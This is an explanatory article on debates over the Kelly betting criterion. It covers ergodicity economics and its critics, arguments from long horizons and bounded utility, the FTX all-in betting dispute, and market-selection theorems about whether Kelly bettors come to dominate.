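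Wentworth suggested another way to justify the logarithm. If the order of the bets doesn't matter, a person's preferences should depend only on a sum with one term for each bet, and taking logarithms turns compound returns into such a sum. He said he didn't yet have the full argument, and Demski doubted that symmetry was enough. An expected-money maximiser is also indifferent to the order of the bets. Final wealth is the exponential of the same sum, so the symmetry is compatible with linear utility.

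Peters's approach does differ from logarithmic utility when returns add instead of multiplying. A participant in the 2019 discussion described a player with $30 who can repeatedly flip a coin to gain $15 or lose $11. The average gain is $2 per flip, so someone following Peters accepts. A log bettor considering one flip refuses, because the geometric mean of the two possible outcomes, $45 and $19, is about $29.24, which is less than $30. If the player can go into debt, accepting every flip leads almost surely to great wealth. If not, three tails at the start end the game, because the losses total $33.

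### The economists' criticisms

Peters calls his programme ergodicity economics, and economists have mostly received it badly. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, objected that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity, and that growth rates can mispredict people's preferences. Peters (2020) replied in the same journal. A blog post, *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021), argues that the psychological assumptions hidden in his method are at least as odd as those he criticises.

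Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compared the two theories on a standard investment problem. An investor puts a share θ of their wealth in a risky fund with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe asset that pays r. The long-run growth rate is

r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²

which is greatest at θ = (μ − r)/σ². In the usual expected-utility model, the last term is multiplied by γ, a measure of the investor's aversion to risk, and the best share is (μ − r)/(γσ²). The two agree when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. If the fund returns 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and has a volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser invests 125% of their wealth, using borrowed money. Someone with γ = 3 invests about 42%, and nothing in the growth argument shows that they are making a mistake.

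Toda's harsher criticism was that the programme yields few testable predictions. He doubted that it could handle even a simple model of someone who earns, spends and saves over three periods. But he acknowledged that the formula for θ is testable. The claim that people take risks differently when returns add than when they multiply is testable too. In an experiment that varied this, subjects' choices implied roughly logarithmic utility when returns multiplied and linear utility when they added. Doctor and his co-authors criticised that experiment as well.

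In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Ford and Kay described ergodicity economics as the old advice to maximise growth "with a new metaphysical justification". They argued that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology, as Peters wants to. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied in the same journal that Ford and Kay had wrongly taken the theory to apply only where uncertainty has disappeared. They added that in laboratory experiments it had made different and sometimes better predictions than expected utility theory. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism was still unanswered. Even if the experiments show that Peters describes some people's behaviour well, they don't give someone who would rather have a higher mean,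 or a safer portfolio, a reason to bet the Kelly amount.

Recent work using time averages tends to assume the disputed step. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) assumes that players maximise the time-average growth of their capital, and shows how to translate the resulting games into ordinary ones. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) ranks investments by their time-average growth rates. A uniform wealth tax lowers all these rates equally, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the paper concludes that the tax doesn't distort the choice of investments.

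The argument recurs on the forum. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* (2023) defends the rule using time averages and calls the logarithm "just a mathematical trick" for finding the best stake. That is true once one has decided to maximise the compound growth factor, but Demski questioned that decision. In the comments on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), a reader objected that Kelly maximises long-term growth whatever a person's utility function. The post's author replied, much as Demski had, that growth rate is one measure among many and that choosing it amounts to declaring logarithmic utility.

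### A game that never ends

Demski wrote that any argument for the Kelly rule must assume logarithmic utility, contain a mistake, or be something he hadn't seen before. Three days later another forum member responded with *A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly*. The post imagines the tripling-coin game going on forever, with a player whose utility is linear in money. Ordinary expected values are infinite or undefined in this game, so the post compares strategies directly.

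Suppose n players use one strategy, n use another, and each flips a coin t times. To find how likely the first group is to have more money in total, the author let t go to infinity first. With the number of players fixed, every player's share of heads approaches 50%, and the Kelly group almost surely ends up richer. Letting n go to infinity afterwards doesn't change that.

If we instead fix the number of flips and let the number of players grow, the result reverses. Each group's average approaches its expected value, so the all-in group comes out ahead. But after 100 flips, a million all-in players would almost certainly all be broke, and it would take about 2¹⁰⁰ of them for one to be likely to have won every flip.

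This produces Kelly betting from linear utility by letting the lucky sequences vanish before counting them, the step Demski had objected to in the argument from typical outcomes. In any game with a fixed last round, a linear bettor should still bet everything. The author acknowledged that an endless game may make no sense, and guessed that a game with a 1% chance of stopping after each round would also give something close to Kelly, but had no proof.

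### What SimonM and Demski conceded

SimonM told Demski that he agreed with most of his long reply but didn't think it applied to his aim. He didn't believe that people know their utility functions well enough to be full Bayesians, and he had wanted to give them some intuition, without proving that the rule was right. Demski admitted that answering as a pure Bayesian had been something of a straw man. He had at first dismissed SimonM's remark about avoiding ruin as "waffling and excuses", but on reflection he entirely agreed with it.

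After Demski's post, SimonM wrote that their views were now much closer. Demski said he had chosen a contrarian title for fun, and SimonM called both of his own titles clickbait. SimonM would still use time averages to explain the Kelly rule, but he hoped not to present them as an argument for it, and he had little confidence in Peters's theory. In a later post, *Never Go Full Kelly*, he advised staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because bettors can't handle the swings and don't fully know their edge.

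### All-in betting after FTX

The dispute took on practical importance when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said that his utility was close to linear in money because he meant to give his fortune away. Caroline Ellison, who ran the associated trading firm Alameda, had written in 2021 that her blog "endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage". Many people concluded that the two did not understand the Kelly rule. A professional gambler argued that betting more than the Kelly amount worsens long-term results even for someone with linear utility.

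One reader reported sending Demski's post to several people who were making this kind of argument and were confident that nobody should stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, even if each further dollar is worth as much to them as the last. By Demski's reasoning, they were wrong. A Kelly bettor would stake only 2% of their money each time. Someone who instead stakes everything ten times in a row has about a 1 in 840 chance of avoiding ruin, but their expected wealth is still 22% higher than if they had never bet.

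A critic of Bankman-Fried therefore has to dispute the claim that his utility was linear, or object to something other than the size of his bets, such as using customers' money. Another participant in the discussion disputed the claim about linear utility. He would stake all of an ordinary donor's charitable funds on a 51% double-or-nothing bet, because one donor's gifts hardly change how much good the next dollar does. He rejected the bet for the very largest donors, because they use up the best opportunities as they give. On this view, he and Bankman-Fried disagreed about how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls for a large donor.

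## Do long horizons or market competition favour Kelly bettors?

Demski had hoped to defend the Kelly rule by arguing that people who don't value money logarithmically for its own sake might still come to value it that way because of the bets they expect to make later.

### The value of money before the last bet

Demski explained the idea with a bus fare. Someone at a bus stop needs $5 for the ride and has no other use for money, so their utility is 1 if they have at least $5 and 0 if they have less. A stranger offers a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin. Having $2.50 is now worth 0.5, because betting it gives an even chance of getting the fare.

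Economists call this the derived utility of the $2.50. *Investing for the Short and the Long Term*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, defines it by working backwards. The derived utility of a sum today is the highest expected derived utility that any available portfolio can achieve one period later. If the stranger offers two bets in a row, $1.25 has a derived utility of 0.25 and $3.75 has a derived utility of 0.75. With many fair bets to come, the steps in derived utility approach a straight line from $0 to $5.

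Linear and logarithmic utility keep their shape under this procedure. Demski thought that each extra round of betting might also bring a risk-averse person's derived utility closer to the logarithm. If so, a trader years from retirement would bet roughly the Kelly amount, whatever they wanted the money for. He tried for some time to prove this, then gave up and read a 1968 paper by the economist Jan Mossin, which SimonM had cited. Mossin had shown that power functions also keep their shape, as long as returns are independent from one round to the next and the bettor can reinvest everything. He called such functions myopic, because a person with one can treat every bet as the last.

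Take a player in the tripling-coin game whose utility is the square root of final wealth. On the last flip they choose the fraction f that maximises

½√(1 + 2f) + ½√(1 − f)

which is greatest at f = 1/2, where it equals about 1.06. With one flip to come, wealth W is therefore worth 1.06√W. The constant doesn't affect any choice, so the player also stakes half on the flip before, and on every flip back to the first. Over 100 flips from $100, this player values staking half each time as highly as a certain $13 million. They value the Kelly strategy at only about $720,000, although it typically leaves them with far more money.

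The same calculation gives a different constant stake for each power function. Relative risk aversion measures how sharply the utility function curves, and equals −x·u″(x)/u′(x) at wealth x.

| Utility of wealth x | Relative risk aversion | Share staked on every flip |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 100% |
| √x | 1/2 | 50% |
| log x (Kelly) | 1 | 25% |
| −1/x | 2 | about 12% |

*The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that the logarithm is the only utility function that is myopic when returns are correlated over time. A log bettor can consider one bet at a time even if today's result gives information about tomorrow's odds, while bettors with other utility functions have to plan ahead. This makes the Kelly rule easier to follow, but it isn't a reason to adopt it.

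### What other utility functions converge to

One commenter told Demski that the myopic functions are a tiny part of all possible utility functions, so some mild assumption might exclude the awkward ones. But for each power function, many other utility functions lead to almost the same investments when the horizon is long. Portfolio turnpike theorems show that an investor with a distant horizon should invest almost exactly like someone with the power or logarithmic utility that their own function resembles at high wealth. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*, trace the idea to Mossin, who suspected that his results would generalise but couldn't see how. Leland extended them in 1972 and gave them their name, and Ross and Hakansson followed in 1974.

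Huberman and Ross (1983) showed in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* that, with some qualifications, the best investment policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth grows. A long horizon therefore produces Kelly betting only for people whose relative risk aversion approaches 1. People whose relative risk aversion approaches 1/2 end up investing like the square-root player.

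Suppose someone's utility is log x + √x. The logarithm matters more at low wealth and the square root at high wealth, so with a distant horizon they invest as if the logarithm weren't there. Guasoni and colleagues similarly concluded that a retirement fund manager who maximises the weighted welfare of all the members tends to act for the least risk-averse among them.

These theorems assume that wealth keeps growing. In *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, Yamamichi (2025) calculated how quickly the convergence happens for investors whose utility is logarithmic or more risk-averse at high wealth. The gap typically shrinks exponentially as the horizon lengthens, at a speed that depends on interest rates and on how soon the investor's utility starts to look like a power function.

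### Bounded utility and tiny probabilities

Alex Mennen defended the Kelly rule on different grounds in *Why bet Kelly?* He argued that if a very unlucky result of one strategy, at the 0.01st percentile, beats a very lucky result of another, at the 99.99th, then the first strategy is better unless outcomes with negligible probability dominate the calculation.

Mennen applied this to two kinds of betting. If the other side limits the size of each bet and the bettor never runs short of money, the strategy with the highest expected profit per bet almost certainly wins in the long run. If the bettor's own wealth is the only limit, the Kelly strategy almost certainly wins instead. So a person whose utility is neither linear nor logarithmic may still have reason to bet as if it were linear in the first case and logarithmic in the second.

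A reader found this unsatisfying, because the case for betting everything depends entirely on the outcomes that Mennen discards. Mennen replied that nobody gets linear utility from money. The argument works, for example, if utility has an upper limit and extra money still matters at the wealth a Kelly bettor is likely to reach. An upper limit alone isn't enough, because someone with the utility function −1/x, which never rises above zero, stakes 12% in the tripling-coin game however many flips remain. Their decision depends on unlikely runs of tails, which Mennen assumes they can ignore.

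Another post with almost the same title, *Why Bet Kelly?*, holds that the Kelly rule is right only for people with logarithmic utility, but it also gives future bets a role. In its example, money saves lives at a constant rate up to some total, after which more money saves nobody. The graph of lives saved against money is a straight line that then goes flat, and working backwards through a long series of bets turns it into a curve that looks surprisingly like a logarithm.

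The tripling coin shows how the bending happens. If only the first $900 of final wealth has any value, then with one flip left, each dollar up to $300 adds $1.50 to the expected useful total, and each dollar from $300 to $900 adds 75 cents. With two flips left, each dollar adds $2.25 up to $100, about $1.13 from $100 to $500, and 56 cents from $500 to $900. Each further flip adds more bends.

How close this comes to Kelly depends on where the limit is. If an unbroken run of heads couldn't take the player past the limit, it never matters and they should stake everything. The post says the best bet may be well above or below the Kelly amount.

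In *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, a 2023 dialogue with two other forum members, Garrett Baker at first expected that even someone with linear utility would bet cautiously early in a long game and boldly near the end. He tried to prove this by working backwards and found, as Demski had, that such a person should stake everything on every bet.

The participants then considered a game that never ends. An all-in bettor almost surely goes broke, while a Kelly bettor's wealth grows past any limit, so bounded utility favours Kelly over betting everything. But one participant, Phil, noticed that someone who bets the Kelly amount or $1, whichever is smaller, also becomes arbitrarily rich. Bounded utility gives a good reason not to risk ruin, but in an endless game it doesn't single out the Kelly stake.

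### The claim that Kelly bettors take over

In 2019, Demski offered an evolutionary argument in the comments on *Meetup Notes*. Bettors who take too much risk go bust and those who take too little grow slowly, so an idealised market should end up with only Kelly bettors. He suggested, with less confidence, that evolved organisms might treat other resources the same way. He didn't expect the argument to cover ordinary people, since someone whose company fails can sleep on a friend's couch and try again.

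The participant who described the $30 game, in which gains and losses are fixed sums, pointed out that selection there would favour players who value money linearly.

*Weird Things About Money* presented the market claim as a theorem, and a commenter there questioned it. Suppose equal numbers of all-in and Kelly bettors start with $1 each, and each bettor has their own coin with a 75% chance of doubling the stake. The Kelly bettors stake half their money each round. After t rounds, the all-in group has about 1.5ᵗ dollars per member and the Kelly group about 1.25ᵗ, if the groups are large enough for the averages to hold.

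With 10,000 people in each group, about 32 all-in bettors should still have money after 20 rounds. Together they would hold about $33 million, compared with less than $900,000 for all the Kelly bettors. After 50 rounds, however, the chance that any of the 32 still has money is less than 1%.

The reply was that people in one market mostly bet on the same events, such as a share price movement or a race result. When everyone's luck is the same, the all-in bettors go broke together. If people had separate coins, they would trade shares in one another's bets until everyone faced the same risks. The commenter accepted this. A Kelly bettor who could spread their money over thousands of independent coins would also earn close to 50% a round with very little risk, so the all-in group would lose most of its advantage.

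Economists have had a similar disagreement. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market as a group, even though each one's share of the wealth eventually falls. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) modelled traders who each bet on a separate coin. They found that the overconfident group wins if the number of traders is taken to infinity before time is, and loses if the order is reversed. They considered the second calculation the right one because real economies have a finite number of traders. But real economies also last for a finite time, so the outcome depends on how the number of traders compares with the length of time.

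### What the economic theorems show

The mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that when the odds are fixed and favourable, a Kelly bettor's wealth almost surely outgrows that of anyone using an essentially different strategy. In a market the odds aren't fixed, because prices depend on what everyone else is buying. Blume and Easley (2007) describe their 1992 result for this case in *Market Competition and Selection*. A trader who saves at least as large a share of their wealth as anyone else, and divides those savings among assets according to the true probabilities, has the fastest-growing share of the market. If nobody else matches that growth, they end up with all the wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would trade this way.

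This is the nearest thing to the theorem Demski had in mind, but it requires much more than logarithmic utility. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each period. Two equally rich log traders can buy one security that pays $1 if it happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. One trader correctly believes the chance is 60%, and the other believes it is 50%. The price of the first security is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is initially 55 cents. If the event happens, the better-informed trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 54.5%, and if not, it falls to 44.4%. After 100 periods the better-informed trader typically has 7.5 times as much as the other, and after 500 periods more than 20,000 times as much, even though both bet the Kelly amount given their beliefs.

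Different saving rates can reverse the result. If the trader with the wrong belief saves 98% of their wealth each period and the better-informed trader saves 95%, the difference in saving outweighs the difference in accuracy, and the better-informed trader's share shrinks towards zero.

In these examples each trader saves a fixed share. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let traders choose how much to save, in markets where people can insure against every event. Attitudes to risk then stop mattering for survival. If traders i and j have discount factors βᵢ and βⱼ, which measure their patience, and assign probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ to what has happened so far, their consumption satisfies

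uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = constant × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × pⱼ/pᵢ

If trader i is as patient as trader j but has less accurate beliefs, the right-hand side almost surely grows without limit. Since total consumption is limited, trader i's consumption must fall towards zero, whatever the shape of their utility function. If both traders are equally patient and have correct beliefs, the ratio stays constant and both survive, even if only one has logarithmic utility.

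A growing economy can even work against log traders. In the equally matched case, if one trader has logarithmic utility and the other square-root utility, then by the time the log trader's consumption has grown tenfold, the other's has grown a hundredfold, so the log trader's share shrinks towards zero. Blume and Easley warn against explaining this by attitudes to risk, because it would also happen in an economy without uncertainty. The utility function determines how willing people are to postpone consumption as well as how they feel about gambles.

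When people can't insure against everything, traders with correct beliefs may be driven out of the market. Over-optimistic buyers can push prices so high that these traders prefer to spend more now and save less. Sandroni found that traders with log utility and correct beliefs still have an advantage in such markets, which gives some support to Demski's claim.

The comparison with natural selection has a mathematical basis in a special case. The economist Thomas Norman showed that, under conditions that include logarithmic utility, traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types spread through a population. But the model assumes logarithmic utility, so the result can't show that selection produces it.

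### Getting ahead of other people

Demski knew of one paper that treated Kelly betting as an evolutionary contest, *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* by Andrew Lo, Allen Orr and Ruixun Zhang. He hadn't studied it closely, but summed up its finding on whether Kelly wins as "sometimes". The paper shows that the best strategy for maximising a bettor's share of total wealth depends on the share they start with.

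A single flip of the tripling coin against a rival who never bets shows why. A player who wants to maximise their expected share of the two players' combined wealth should stake about 24% of their own money if they start with half the total, which is very close to Kelly. If they start with 90% of the total, they should stake only 13%, because there is little left to gain. If they start with less than about 12%, they should stake everything.

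SimonM had also claimed that no strategy beats Kelly more than half the time. Demski accepted this and explained it by saying that no strategy has a higher median. He thought it might matter to people who enjoy being the richest person they know, whatever their utility function. The claim is false as stated. If a bet has a 40% chance of tripling the stake, the Kelly amount is a tenth of the bankroll, and someone who doesn't bet is ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time after one round and 65% of the time after three. The Kelly bettor becomes the likelier leader only over longer periods, with about a 76% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds.

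More rounds don't help a Kelly bettor against a cleverer rival. In the tripling-coin game, suppose the rival stakes half their money on the first flip. If it lands heads, they have $200 to the Kelly bettor's $150, and they copy the Kelly stake from then on to keep their lead. If it lands tails, they have $50 to the Kelly bettor's $75 and stake everything on the second flip. If that lands heads, they lead by $150 to $112.50 and again switch to the Kelly stake. The rival has a 75% chance of taking a permanent lead and a 25% chance of ruin.

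Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved a version of the claim that does hold. Before the betting starts, the Kelly player multiplies their bankroll by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, which leaves the average bankroll unchanged. If a rival would otherwise have ended with V times the Kelly player's wealth, the rival now comes out ahead with probability at most V/2. V averages at most 1, so the rival wins at most half the time. In the 40% example, the person who doesn't bet now wins exactly half the time. The extra gamble removes the advantage a rival gets from arranging many narrow wins and a few heavy defeats, but few real investors would want to take it.

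Scott Garrabrant, another writer on the forum, later returned to the evolutionary argument in a series of posts about what he called geometric rationality. He suggested that natural selection may have inclined people to follow the Kelly rule, since Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money if they have enough time. He offered people's natural caution about risk as evidence, but said the question was probably empirical and that he hadn't looked deeply into the data. His main argument for the rule was that a person should be fair to the different possibilities they believe in, which he thought applied even to someone with a single bet left to make.
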